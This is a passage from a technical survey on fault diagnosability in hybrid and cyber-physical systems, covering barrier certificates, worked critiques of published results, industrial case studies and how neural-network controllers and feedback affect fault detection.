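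The result also covers only a weak property, time-abstract diagnosability, where the observer records the order of events and the measured ranges but not the time between events. Cassez's example of a fault that shows only in the time between two events would therefore count as undiagnosable. The game also sets no limit on how long detection can take.

According to Bresolin and Capiluppi, the diagnoser can win exactly when it has no reachable loop of uncertain sets. This condition is too strict, because such loops can be harmless, as they were for the observer of the cooling valve who saw only "open" and "dry". Applying the twin-plant test to the automaton of groups avoids the mistake. The test takes time polynomial in the number of groups, but for most of these classes that number is exponential in the size of the hybrid automaton.

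For systems outside the decidable classes, an engineer can analyse a simpler model that allows every run of the original and possibly others. If the simpler model is diagnosable, so is the original, but the simpler model may fail to be diagnosable only because of its extra runs. Di Benedetto, Di Gennaro and D'Innocenzo used timed automata as the simpler models in 2011, according to Zhong, Dong and colleagues (2024) in *Verification of Diagnosability for Cyber-Physical Systems*. In *Verification of Hybrid Automata Diagnosability with Measurement Uncertainty*, Deng, D'Innocenzo and colleagues build the simpler model from trajectories of the original system, and their definition of diagnosability limits both the detection delay and the measurement error.

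### Definitions with a margin of error

Zhong and colleagues consider systems that move in discrete steps. At each step, the state $x$ and an input $u$ determine the next state $f(x,u)$, and the output is $h(x)$. The observer doesn't know the input. Some states form a faulty set $X_F$, and a run counts as faulty once it enters this set, even if it later leaves.

The system is $\delta$-approximate $K$-diagnosable if

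$$\max_{0 \le i \le k+K} \|h(x_i) - h(\hat x_i)\| > \delta$$

for every run $x$ that first enters $X_F$ at some step $k$ and every run $\hat x$ that stays out of $X_F$ up to step $k+K$. In words, the outputs of a faulty run and a healthy run must differ by more than $\delta$ at least once, no later than $K$ steps after the fault. Outputs no more than $\delta$ apart count as indistinguishable. The observer receives an output at every step, so this definition follows Bollig's convention of an observer who can count steps.

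In *On Approximate Diagnosability of Nonlinear Systems*, De Santis, Pola and Di Benedetto (2017) put a margin of error around the faulty states. The diagnoser must raise the alarm within some fixed number of steps $\Delta$ after the state enters the faulty set. An alarm need only mean that the state came within distance $\rho$ of the faulty set during the last $\Delta$ steps. The observer receives rounded measurements, and two runs look alike only if all of these are equal.

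### Replacing the states with a grid

De Santis and colleagues test their property on a finite model, which they build by laying one grid over the states and another over the inputs. For each state and input on the grids, they compute the next state and round it to the state grid. The test for finite systems then applies, with a small change to allow for the margin $\rho$.

Rounding errors could accumulate until the finite model no longer resembled the original. The method therefore requires incremental stability, which means that two runs with the same inputs draw closer together, wherever they start. Suppose the difference between two temperatures shrinks by at least 5% at each step and rounding adds an error of at most $\eta$. The total error can never exceed

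$$\eta\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots) = 20\,\eta.$$

More generally, suppose every run of each model stays within $\varepsilon$ of some run of the other. If the finite model is diagnosable with a margin of $k\eta$ around a slightly enlarged faulty set, the original is diagnosable with any margin $\rho > 2\varepsilon + k\eta$. By a companion result, a failed test on the finite model can prove that the original is not diagnosable to a given accuracy.

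The grid soon becomes too large as rooms are added. To keep the total error under 0.1 °C in the example, $\eta$ must be 0.005 °C, which gives a grid spacing of 0.01 °C. A single room with a range of 15 °C has 1,500 grid points, two rooms have 2.25 million, and ten have about $6 \times 10^{31}$. De Santis and colleagues find that time and memory grow exponentially with the number of state variables and inputs. Zhong and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a related method that De Santis and the same two colleagues presented in *Approximate diagnosis of metric systems*.

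Incremental stability also excludes many ordinary faults. If a valve sticks permanently and the model records this in its state, the states of a stuck system and a healthy one never converge, even with the same inputs. The method suits transient faults, such as a temperature passing briefly through a forbidden range. But the effects of such a fault fade as the faulty and healthy runs converge, so an observer who doesn't detect it soon may never detect it.

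### A certificate that the count never ends

Zhong and colleagues avoid the grid by turning diagnosability into a question of safety, meaning whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state. They run two copies of the system side by side, as in the twin plant, and add a small automaton that watches both:

1. Before the fault, the automaton waits as long as the outputs of the two copies are within $\delta$ of each other.
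2. When the first copy enters $X_F$ while the second is still healthy, it starts to count, and it adds one at each further step.
3. If the outputs ever differ by more than $\delta$, or the second copy enters $X_F$, it discards the pair for good.
4. If the pair survives for $K$ steps after the fault, the count reaches its end.

The system is $\delta$-approximate $K$-diagnosable exactly when the count can never reach its end. To prove this without listing the states, Zhong and colleagues use a barrier certificate. This is a function $B$ of the two copies' states and the automaton's state that satisfies three conditions:

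- $B \le 0$ at every possible start.
- $B > 0$ whenever the count is at its end.
- $B$ never increases from one step to the next, whatever the inputs, unless the automaton has already discarded the pair.

A run that starts at or below zero and never rises can't reach a point where $B$ is positive.

A simplified version of the cooled vessel has a certificate that one can check by hand. Suppose the controller keeps the valve open, a healthy vessel cools by 1 °C per minute, and a vessel whose valve has stuck shut warms by 1 °C per minute. Let $D$ be the temperature of the faulty copy minus that of the healthy one. After the fault, $D$ grows by 2 °C per minute. A suitable certificate is

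$$B = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{before the fault,}\\ 2(i-1) - \delta - D & \text{at count } i = 1, \dots, K,\\ 2(K - \delta) & \text{at the end of the count,}\end{cases}$$

with a large negative value for discarded pairs and a large positive one for impossible combinations, such as a running count with a working valve. When the count starts, $D$ is at least $-\delta$, so $B$ is at most zero. At each later step, $2(i-1)$ and $D$ both grow by 2, so $B$ stays the same. A pair can reach the end only if $D$ is still at most $\delta$, which would require $B$ to have been at least $2(K-\delta)$ just before. The certificate is therefore valid whenever $K > \delta$. For $\delta = 0.5$ °C it proves that the outputs separate within one minute of the fault.

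### How to find a certificate

For more complex systems, a computer has to find $B$. Zhong and colleagues use one polynomial for each state of the automaton and give two ways to find the coefficients.

One way to find a certificate is to guess its coefficients and check them. The program picks some sample states and inputs and chooses coefficients that satisfy the conditions at those points. This is easy because the conditions are linear in the coefficients. A solver then searches all states and inputs for a point that violates the conditions. If it finds one, the program adds it to the samples and tries again. If it finds none, the certificate is valid. The loop may reach its iteration limit without an answer. If no coefficients fit the samples, the engineer has to try other polynomials.

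The alternative is sum-of-squares programming, which requires $f$ and $h$ to be polynomials. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative, so the method replaces each condition with the requirement that a certain polynomial be a sum of squares. Standard convex optimisation can solve the resulting problem without samples.

A quadratic certificate for two copies of a ten-room system has 231 coefficients for each state of the automaton, far fewer than the $6 \times 10^{31}$ points of the grid. The search for these coefficients can still be slow, because the solver has to cover every combination of states and inputs. It can also fail even when the fault is diagnosable, because a quadratic may not be enough.

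*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) notes that a safe discrete-time system always has some certificate. For example, $B$ can be 0 at every point the system can reach and 1 everywhere else. But writing that function down requires already knowing which points are reachable, and the function need not resemble a polynomial. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that a polynomial certificate exists whenever a system is safe with some margin. That result covers only systems with random noise over a fixed period, whereas a diagnosability proof has to cover faults that occur at any time.

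Newer methods for finding certificates could also help with diagnosability, although they address safety in general. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a neural network as the certificate. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates, and logic solvers or the proof checker Lean verify them. In *Verification of Approximate Prognosability via Barrier Certificates*, Dong, Zhong and colleagues apply barrier certificates to prediction, where the observer must raise the alarm before the fault occurs.

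Zhong and colleagues also describe a function $V$ meant to prove that a system is not diagnosable within $K$ steps. From any state of the two copies and the automaton, some input must lower $V$, so that the run must eventually reach the end of the count. As printed, the condition also applies to discarded pairs, which stay discarded, so $V$ would have to keep falling among them. No polynomial can do this over a closed and bounded set of states, because it has a minimum there that no input can lower. A simpler proof is a single pair of runs that reaches the end of the count, which anyone can check by simulation.

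### Raising the alarm

While the system runs, Zhong and colleagues' diagnoser tracks the set $M$ of healthy states that fit all the measurements so far. At each step it does the following:

1. Compute every state that the system can reach from $M$ in one step with any input.
2. Keep those whose output is within $\delta$ of the new measurement.
3. Remove the faulty states.
4. Raise the alarm if nothing remains.

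This is the continuous counterpart of Bozzano and colleagues' maximal diagnoser. If the sets are exact and the model is correct, it never raises a false alarm, because the true state of a healthy system always stays in $M$.

Exact sets are often impossible to compute. In that case, Zhong and colleagues suggest using a slightly smaller set so that the diagnoser still detects every fault. But a smaller set can leave out the true state of a healthy system and cause a false alarm. A slightly larger set rules out false alarms but can delay or prevent detection.

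The paper also makes a mistake about measurement error. It assumes that each measurement can be wrong by up to $\delta$, and its definition distinguishes outputs that are more than $\delta$ apart. But a measurement halfway between two outputs $2\delta$ apart is within $\delta$ of both. The proofs that the diagnoser works assume that if a measurement is within $\delta$ of two outputs, the outputs are within $\delta$ of each other, when they are only guaranteed to be within $2\delta$.

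For example, suppose the vessel's valve sticks when the liquid is at 30 °C, and a minute later the liquid is at 31 °C. A healthy vessel could be at 31 °C and then 30 °C at the same two times. If the thermometer can be wrong by 0.5 °C, it can read 30.5 °C both times in either vessel, and the earlier readings can also lie halfway between the two vessels' temperatures. The observer therefore can't be sure of the fault after one minute, even though the certificate for $\delta = 0.5$ is valid for $K = 1$. After two minutes the temperatures are 32 °C and 29 °C, and no reading is within 0.5 °C of both.

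If the sensors can be wrong by up to $\delta$, proving $2\delta$-approximate $K$-diagnosability fixes this problem, and the alarm will then come within $K$ steps. For the vessel this means $K > 2\delta$, which gives the correct answer of two minutes. De Santis and colleagues' definition avoids the problem because it compares the rounded measurements themselves.

### The two-room case study

Zhong and colleagues test their method on two heated rooms with a thermometer in each. Both rooms start between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, the air outside is at 10 °C and the heaters are at 50 °C. The fault occurs when both rooms are between 24 and 26 °C. With $\delta = 0.5$ °C, they report that the system is diagnosable within five steps but not within three. Both search methods produced quadratic certificates for the five-step result. In a simulation with the heaters at half power, the rooms entered the faulty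 range at step 5. The set of healthy states became empty at step 6 according to the text and at step 7 according to the figure caption, both within the five-step limit.

However, the five-step result can't be right for the equations in the paper. If both rooms have temperature $T$ and heater setting $u$ between 0 and 1, the equations reduce to

$$T(k+1) = (0.95 - 0.145\,u)\,T(k) + 7.25\,u + 0.4.$$

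One step at full power heats both rooms from 20 °C to 23.75 °C. A setting of about 0.27 then takes them to 24.0 °C, which counts as a fault, while a setting of about 0.25 takes them to 23.9 °C, which doesn't. If the heaters then stay off, the 0.1 °C gap between the two runs shrinks by 5% at every step. The outputs of the faulty and healthy runs never differ by more than 0.15 °C, even with the differences in both rooms combined. The system is therefore not 0.5-approximate $K$-diagnosable for any $K$.

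The printed certificates also do not satisfy their conditions. The guess-and-check certificate must never increase, but it rises from about −2.3 to 1.1 when both rooms in both copies warm from 20 to 23.75 °C. The sum-of-squares certificate must be positive at the end of the count, but it is about −927,000 at that point when every temperature is 20 °C.

The result would still fail with different coefficients. If $f$ and $h$ are continuous and a healthy run can pass arbitrarily close to a faulty one, their outputs can stay within $\delta$ of each other for any finite number of steps. The definition of Zhong and colleagues therefore suits faults that are separate from healthy behaviour, such as a valve that either works or is stuck, but not faults defined by a threshold that a quantity can approach gradually.

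De Santis and colleagues' margin $\rho$ solves this problem by allowing an alarm for a run that narrowly missed the faulty set. With thermometers accurate to 0.5 °C and $\rho = 1$ °C, no certificate is needed for the two rooms. The observer can raise the alarm whenever the measured temperatures are within 0.5 °C of the faulty range. This detects every fault immediately, and at each alarm the true temperatures are within 1 °C of the faulty range. A proof becomes useful when the sensors don't measure the faulty quantity directly.

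## How well has the theory worked on real equipment?

Researchers have applied the theory successfully to models of real equipment, but the best-documented cases do not extend to equipment in service. In 2013 Zaytoon and Lafortune listed applications in manufacturing, heating, transport, copiers, telecommunications, batch mixing and computer security. They described these as proofs of concept and wrote that applying the results to real systems still needed "an important effort".

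### Building a model from parts

Drawing the automaton of a whole plant by hand is seldom practical. *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) starts instead with a small automaton for each component. In its first example, a valve can be closed, open, stuck closed or stuck open, and a pump can be off, on, failed off or failed on. A third automaton gives the order of the controller's commands.

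A program then combines the components. An event that several components share, such as "open valve", can occur only when all of those components can take part. Other events, such as the valve sticking, involve one component and leave the rest unchanged. The program drops every combination of states that the system can't reach. If only the valve can fail, 12 of the 32 combinations remain.

The engineer also writes a table of the sensor readings for each combination. With a pressure sensor on the pump and a flow sensor at the valve, it comes to this:

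| Pump | Valve | Pressure sensor | Flow sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| not running | any position | no pressure | no flow |
| running | open or stuck open | pressure | flow |
| running | closed or stuck closed | pressure | no flow |

Nothing in the component models expresses the fact that water flows only when the pump runs and the valve is open. That fact enters through the table. The program turns the table into events by three rules:

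1. A command carries the readings that follow it, so "open valve" becomes, for example, "open valve; pressure, no flow".
2. An unobservable event that doesn't change the readings stays as it is.
3. If an unobservable event does change the readings, the program adds an observable event after it, such as "flow changes to no flow".

The result is an ordinary discrete-event model. In the cooling valve example from the earlier sections, the first rule merges "open" with the reading after it. A stuck valve then gives "open; no flow", and the delay bound falls from 2 to 1. But this works only if the reading has settled. If the water takes a few seconds to reach the sensor and the program records the reading at once, a healthy valve also gives "open; no flow", and the diagnoser raises a false alarm.

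Most of the labour goes into the component models and the table. Building the component models requires someone who knows the equipment and can judge how much detail to include, though a good valve model can be reused in the next plant. Engineers must write a new table for each plant because it depends on how the parts interact. Sampath and colleagues also model a nitric acid cooler with six component models, which combine into 646 states and 1,764 transitions. They give the heat exchanger no automaton, so the table must supply the temperature reading for each relevant combination of valves, pump, load, sensor and controller. Lafortune and colleagues recall that model building took significant effort during the original project.

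A diagnoser that works from event sequences has to start at the same time as the plant, from a known state. Zaytoon and Lafortune say this is not always easy in real systems. Diagnosers that work from the plant's current outputs can start at any time, but they generally handle intermittent faults poorly.

The Michigan group wrote a program library, UMDES, between 1994 and 1996 to build diagnosers and search them for indeterminate cycles. For the 1996 paper, they also used MEC, a French program, to combine the component models. UMDES later became part of DESUMA, a tool the group developed with Laurie Ricker of Mount Allison University in Canada. In 2013, however, Zaytoon and Lafortune were still asking for easy-to-use, general-purpose tools.

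### A heating plant on paper

Sampath and colleagues applied the method to the heating side of a building's ventilation system. The model has a fan, a valve, a pump, a boiler, a controller and a "load", which represents the demand for heat. In the first version, the valve and the controller can fail and the only sensor measures flow. The combined model has 104 states and its diagnoser has 158.

The diagnoser can detect some faults quickly. Suppose the power comes on, the thermostat signals that no heat is needed, and the controller opens the valve anyway. These three events establish that the controller has failed on, meaning that it always acts as if heat were needed. If the pump then starts and no water flows, the valve must also be stuck closed.

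The paper concludes that this version is diagnosable under the weaker definition, which requires detection only after an indicator event has put the faulty part to use. This is reasonable for the valve.

The result means little for the controller. The indicator for a controller that has failed on is the command "close valve", and the indicator for one that has failed off is "open valve". A controller with either fault never issues the command that indicates it, so the definition never requires the diagnoser to detect the fault. A change in the demand for heat would be a better indicator, since a failed controller responds to it wrongly or not at all.

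In the second version, both the pump and the valve can fail, and the plant has a pressure sensor and a flow sensor. The model has 130 states and its diagnoser has 245. The plant is not diagnosable because once the pump has failed off, no water flows whatever the valve does, so the observer can't detect a stuck valve. Replacing the flow sensor with one that registers the valve's position makes the plant diagnosable with the same number of sensors.

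This failure is less serious than it sounds, because it happens only when there are two faults at once, and the diagnoser still detects the dead pump. A technician who repairs the pump will find out about the valve fault the next time the controller uses the valve. Fixing the valve then takes a second visit, which matters when the parts are hard to reach.

Sayed Mouchaweh, Phillipot and Carré Ménétrier (2005) use the same remedy in *Detectability and Diagnosability of Discrete Event Systems*. If the diagnosability test fails, the engineer changes the sensor table. The paper illustrates the method on a manufacturing system.

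The heating results come from models, not from a running plant. Sampath later spent a summer at Johnson Controls and, according to Lafortune and colleagues, built a diagnostic engine for a newer kind of ventilation unit. The results appeared in an internal company report.

### A copier's paper feeder

Discrete-event models represent gradual wear poorly. A solenoid that weakens slightly each week never produces an event that marks the start of the fault. Sampath worked on a machine with this problem at Xerox, the paper feeder of a digital copier, and used it as the example in *A hybrid approach to failure diagnosis of industrial systems* (Sampath, 2001).

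The Xerox patent *Systems and methods for a hybrid diagnostic approach of real time diagnosis*, by Sampath, Godambe and colleagues, describes the design in detail. The controller switches a feed motor, a motor that raises the paper stack, and a solenoid that controls sheet feeding. One sensor detects when a sheet arrives, and another checks the height of the stack. If a sheet fails to arrive, any of several parts could be at fault.

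Xerox wanted to identify the part without adding more hardware, so the design uses virtual sensors, which are programs that compute extra readings from signals the machine already produces. Two of them are simple counters. One counts the sheets fed and the other keeps track of the stack-height readings from one sheet to the next. The third works as follows:

1. It records the current in the ground return line, which is the total drawn by all the feeder's parts.
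2. It extracts the peak current and the strength of the signal at various frequencies.
3. It compares these figures with clusters of earlier measurements, one for normal operation and one for each kind of failure.
4. It passes the number of the nearest cluster to the diagnoser as an event.

Using these events together with the commands and the two real sensors, the diagnoser covers stalled motors, broken and degraded solenoids, damaged feed rolls and an empty tray. Degradation can be treated as a discrete fault like the others once someone has decided how much wear counts as degraded.

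One drawback is that engineers have to feed a number of sheets with the machine in each failure mode to define the clusters, so somebody has to obtain or imitate every faulty part. A proof of diagnosability also assumes that the classifier always picks the right cluster. If it took one healthy sheet in a hundred as a sign of a degraded solenoid, a diagnoser that treats this event as proof would raise a false alarm within the first few hundred sheets. A definition based on confidence, such as AA-diagnosability, would suit such a sensor better than one based on certainty. The patent and the paper describe a design for real hardware, but neither is evidence that office copiers used it successfully.

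Others at Xerox, including Koutsoukos and Zhao, put wear into the model itself. *Fault Modeling for Monitoring and Diagnosis of Sensor-Rich Hybrid Systems* describes faults by parameters in a hybrid automaton, which can represent both sudden failure and gradual degradation. A discrete-event model then directs the signal analysis, so the program doesn't have to fully process all the sensor data.

### Alarms in a telecommunications network

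The heating plant has six component models. A telephone or data network may have hundreds, too many to combine into one model. French researchers took up this problem around 2000. Rozé and Cordier (2002) extended the diagnoser to telecommunication networks in *Diagnosing Discrete-Event Systems*, and Pencolé and Cordier (2004) did without a combined model in *A formal framework for the decentralised diagnosis of large scale discrete event systems*.

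One test case is a model of a real ring of four multiplexers in the Paris region, from a project with France Telecom and Alcatel. The model consists of 72 automata that average fewer than five states each, but combined they would have about $5.6 \times 10^{47}$ states.

One fault in such a ring can set off dozens of alarms as neighbouring equipment reacts, and a second fault can suppress some of them. For example, if a control station reports through a switch and the switch is down, the operator never receives the station's message. Pencolé and Cordier's program handles the alarms in batches:

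1. For each component, it finds every local behaviour that would explain the alarms from that component.
2. It eliminates local behaviours that are incompatible with what the other components could have done.
3. It merges the explanations of components that affected each other, and leaves the rest separate.

The project partners defined eight fault scenarios with 4 to 36 alarms each. The program diagnosed each one in 1.3 to 3.6 seconds on a single 1 GHz computer. Without the second step, the times ranged from 3 seconds to more than five minutes. When the merging order was also poor, six of the eight scenarios took more than five minutes.

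The method is fast because faults stay fairly local. Even in the worst scenario, the largest group of interacting components contained 40 of the 72, and each scenario split into at least 25 independent parts. The method would speed up diagnosis much less in a network where every fault affected every component. Zaytoon and Lafortune warn that exchanging information between local diagnosers can also take a lot of computation unless the subsystems are connected in a tree structure.

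These times measure computation, not the delay between a fault and its detection. An operator would also have to wait for all the alarms in a batch to arrive. Alarms in this ring come in bursts, so Pencolé and Cordier could treat each burst as complete. They did not run the program on live traffic in these experiments.

The program found the true faults in every scenario, but it also found other combinations of faults that would have produced the same alarms, so an operator gets a short list rather than a certain answer. Modular diagnosis makes it possible to monitor a network whose combined model is too large to store, but it doesn't prove in advance that the alarms will always be enough to identify the fault.

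### Faults that nobody listed

In each of these three cases, the engineers had to list the faults in advance. An alternative is to model only healthy behaviour and raise an alarm whenever the plant does something the model doesn't allow. For the cooling valve, such a model is just the healthy cycle. The sequence "open, dry" isn't part of that cycle, so it raises an alarm whether the cause is a stuck valve, a dead pump or a blockage that nobody thought of.

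Zaytoon and Lafortune describe a practical version that Roth, Lesage and Litz (2011) developed for manufacturing. A program first builds the fault-free model from records of the controller's inputs and outputs. When the plant departs from this model, the program compares expected and observed events. Missing or unexpected events point to the likely faulty part, much as residuals do in a continuous system.

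The drawback is a high rate of false alarms. If the controller of the cooling valve never paused while the program was recording, the first harmless pause will look like a fault. Longer recordings help, but they may still miss rare healthy events. An engineer also can no longer guarantee that a particular fault will be detected, because the model contains no faulty behaviour to test.

A wrong model can be worse than an incomplete list of faults. Suppose the engineer in the pump and valve example left sensor failures out of the model. If the pressure sensor fails and reads "no pressure" while water is flowing, the readings match no row of the table. The diagnoser's set of possible states becomes empty, which at least shows that the model is wrong. If the flow sensor fails and reads "no flow" while the pump is running, the readings match a valve that is stuck closed, so the diagnoser reports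 that fault with complete certainty even though the valve is healthy.

Adding sensor failures to the model prevents this mistake but can make a fault undiagnosable, as with the cooling valve's flow sensor. Zaytoon and Lafortune cite work by Takai on uncertainty about the plant itself. Takai starts from several possible models and looks for one diagnoser that detects the fault within a bounded number of steps whichever model is right. This suits a flexible production line with a known set of configurations, but it doesn't help if the real plant matches none of the models.

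### Models learned from data

Learning a model from records could save much of the labour, but it depends on what the records contain. Steude, Diedrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* that labelling old sensor data with the faults that occurred is slow and error-prone, especially when marking the time each fault began. They therefore train only on data from normal operation. The engineer also supplies a list of which signals belong to which subsystem and a graph of which subsystems can pass faults on to which others.

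A neural network learns to reconstruct the normal signals. During operation, the program marks a subsystem as abnormal when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. It then scores how well each subsystem explains the pattern, based on how many abnormal subsystems it could have affected, how close they are in the graph, whether it is abnormal itself, and whether a chain of abnormal subsystems leads away from it.

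Steude and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials on systems with 5 to 100 subsystems. The results were as follows:

| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Only the true cause named | 30 |
| True cause named among others, list shorter than the list of abnormal subsystems | 43 |
| True cause named, list no shorter | 9 |
| True cause marked abnormal but not named | 8 |
| True cause not marked abnormal | 10 |

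So the program's answer included the true cause in 82% of trials. The misses occurred mainly when the simulated fault was subtle.

They also used recordings from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a small research plant with six stages and 51 signals. The faults were deliberate attacks. In 8 of the 11 attacks they selected, the program named at least one of the attacked stages. Even a program that always named the first stage would have been right six times, because six of the attacks involved that stage. One attack produced no symptoms that the network could detect. In another, the network marked the attacked stage as abnormal, but the scoring step picked a different one.

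These figures are not comparable with a proof of diagnosability, because the program identifies a subsystem rather than a specific fault, and it isn't guaranteed to detect any particular fault or to do so by a deadline. But it needs far less prior knowledge than the heating model did, so it may be the only practical choice for a large plant that nobody has modelled.

The graph remains a weak point. Steude and colleagues mention that others have used large language models to extract causal information about such plants, which could save the engineer from drawing the graph. They did not test this in their trials. In the simulations the graph was correct by construction, and for the water plant they drew it from the documentation and could not fully confirm it. The 82% therefore leaves out the errors that a wrong graph would add.

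## What does a neural-network controller change?

The definition of diagnosability still applies when the controller is a neural network, and an observer who records the commands can often detect a plant fault without knowing how the network computed them. However, it is harder to decide what counts as a fault when the network itself gives a bad command. Diagnosis also gets harder if the controller keeps learning, because learning changes the system that the engineer tested.

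### The closed loop is still a dynamical system

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as sensor readings, into another, such as valve positions. *DeepFault* (2019) describes it as a function with parameters. Training adjusts these parameters, the weights. Once training stops, the weights $\theta$ are constants and the network is a fixed function $\pi_\theta$. If the plant moves from $x(k)$ to $f(x(k),u(k))$ under the command $u(k)$, and the sensors read $h(x(k))$, the plant and the network together obey

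$$x(k+1) = f\big(x(k),\, \pi_\theta(h(x(k)))\big).$$

This is an ordinary dynamical system with a definite set of runs. Diagnosability depends only on which of those runs produce the same observations, so the same definition applies whether $\pi_\theta$ has two parameters or two million. The number of parameters does, however, greatly affect how much work it takes to test the property.

Some networks choose their commands partly at random. The engineer then has to allow for every command the network might choose, or use one of the probabilistic definitions. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) considers only networks that always take the same action in the same state, on the grounds that many safety-critical applications can't accept random actions.

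### Plant, computer or network

Suppose a cooled vessel overheats while a neural network controls its valve. The valve may have stuck, the same fault as before. The computer may have run the network incorrectly. Or the computer may have run the network correctly and still issued a bad command.

Computing errors are clearly defined as departures from the output the same weights would give if nothing went wrong. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) applies this standard to brief hardware faults that silently corrupt a network's output. Networks tolerate many small errors, so a fault usually changes the result only if it causes a large deviation. The paper proposes limiting the range of values in selected layers to reduce such deviations. An observer who receives the network's inputs could also repeat the calculation on a second computer and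 compare the results.

Repeating the calculation on a second computer doesn't help if both run the same faulty software. According to *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), bugs in deep-learning software can come from the program code, the underlying framework or the data. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe one such risk in a system they built to control chilled-water valves in hotels. If the program fails to load a saved network and starts a new one with random weights without warning, it outputs noise but appears to work normally. Their program therefore won't start if the saved network doesn't fit.

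### When is a bad command a fault?

If the computer has run the network correctly, there is no correct calculation to compare the command with. *Arachne* (2019), a paper on repairing networks, questions whether a misbehaving network contains a fault. A network's errors emerge from training and its developers expect some of them, whereas programmers put faults into code by mistake. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) likewise says that a wrong classification need not mean a bug, since no network can guarantee perfect accuracy.

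Industrial standards don't settle the question. In the car industry, ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. ISO 21448 covers "functional insufficiencies", where a component works as built but can't handle the situation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that, under ISO 21448, these should not be treated as equivalent to faults because they call for different measures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls both "faults" because both corrupt what the vehicle perceives.

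Standards differ on whether a fault comes before or after an error. Under ISO 26262, a fault can manifest as an error, while in the software standard that *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows, a fault is the manifestation of an error.

A bad command from a correctly executed network fits ISO 21448 better. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024), which applies the standard to a program that plans a car's path, explains that the insufficiency may lie in the specification or in the system's technical capabilities. A car controlled by a network might follow the one in front too closely because nobody specified a safe distance, or because the network can't judge distance well in rain.

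For diagnosability, a precise condition that separates faulty runs from healthy ones matters more than the label given to a fault. Zolfagharian and colleagues give two such conditions. A run has a functional fault if it reaches a state that violates a stated requirement, such as "no collisions". It has a reward fault if the total reward, the score that training tries to maximise, falls to or below a chosen threshold. In their example, a car gains a point for each time step above 60 miles per hour and loses one for each step below. Driving at 25 miles per hour throughout is a reward fault even though nothing unsafe happens. The two conditions can also conflict, because a car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner and score better.

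Ali and colleagues avoided a similar conflict in their hotels by not including a bonus for low energy use in the reward. With such a bonus, a network could have obtained it by keeping the valve closed while the rooms became uncomfortable. As with the cooled vessel, an observer would need the commands as well as the temperature to distinguish this from a valve stuck shut.

Zhong and colleagues' definition covers functional faults, so when a requirement has a sharp limit, such as "open the valve above 80 °C", alarms for near misses must again be allowed.

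### How feedback hides faults

Feedback makes plant faults harder to see, whether or not the controller is a neural network. A controller corrects differences between the readings and a target, so it also corrects much of a fault's effect. Esna Ashari and Feron give this as the reason that faults are harder to detect in a closed loop. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) warns that, because the controller holds the system in place, a loss of stability can go unnoticed until the system is about to become unstable.

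Suppose a room is $x$ degrees warmer than the air outside. At each step it loses a tenth of this difference and gains heat from a heater:

$$x(k+1) = 0.9\,x(k) + b\,u(k).$$

The target is 10 degrees and a healthy heater has $b = 1$, so the command $u = 1$ holds the room at the target. A fault then reduces $b$ to 0.6. The observer's thermometer can be wrong by up to 0.3 degrees.

Without feedback, the command stays at 1 and the temperature drops to 9.6, then to 9.24, and continues falling towards 6. A healthy room never gives a reading below 9.7. Two steps after the fault, the reading is at most 9.54, so the observer is certain that the fault has occurred.

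Now let a controller with memory adjust the command. To keep the numbers simple, suppose it has its own exact thermometer. It remembers its last command, works out from the drop in temperature how weak the heater has become, and compensates:

| Step after the fault | Command | Temperature after the step | Heat missing because of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.6 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 10 | 0.91 |
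| 3 and later | 1.67 | 10 | 0.67 |

The temperature dips once and returns to the target. If the observer's readings are 10, 9.8, 10, 10 and so on, the room may have dipped to 9.6, or it may have stayed at 10 while the thermometer read slightly low. Later readings can't show which happened. The observer might get a reading of 9.5 during the dip, which would reveal it, but the readings alone can't guarantee detection.

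The controller's memory removes the evidence of the fault here. A controller without memory that sets $u = 1 + 0.9(10 - x)$ would let the room settle at 9.375 degrees, and the observer would be certain of the fault after four steps. Neural networks aren't special in this respect, because many conventional controllers also have memory and remove this kind of lasting gap by adding up past errors.

Networks that combine data from several sensors can hide sensor faults in a similar way. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods for fusing camera, radar and laser data compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it.

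### What recorded commands reveal

The heater's fault leaves a clear trace in the commands, which rise from 1 to 1.67 for the same temperature. An observer who records them can compute the residual

$$r(k) = y(k+1) - 0.9\,y(k) - u(k),$$

where $y$ is the thermometer reading. In a healthy room the true temperatures cancel and only the reading errors $v$ remain. They can add up to 0.57 in a single step, which is too much for a reliable alarm. Over two steps they partly cancel:

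$$\frac{r(k)+r(k+1)}{2} = \frac{v(k+2) + 0.1\,v(k+1) - 0.9\,v(k)}{2}.$$

Since each error is at most 0.3, this average stays between −0.3 and 0.3. After the fault, the missing heat lowers it by 0.65 over the first two steps and by more after that, so even with the worst reading errors it is below −0.35. An alarm set at −0.3 is never false and always comes within two steps of the fault.

This calculation doesn't use the network's weights, so it would work for any controller whose commands average more than 1.5 over two successive steps after the fault. An observer that shared the controller's thermometer and had an exact copy of the network could calculate the commands instead of recording them, but keeping a log is simpler. Li and colleagues also recommend working directly with inputs and outputs, because the usual closed-loop view mixes the effects of attacks with those of faults and other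 uncertainties.

Unknown disturbances can hide the fault again. If draughts can remove up to 1 degree per step, a healthy room might lose an extra 0.40 degrees, then 0.91, then 0.67 at every later step. Its temperatures would be the same as in the table, so the controller would issue the same commands and no observer could tell the healthy room from the faulty one.

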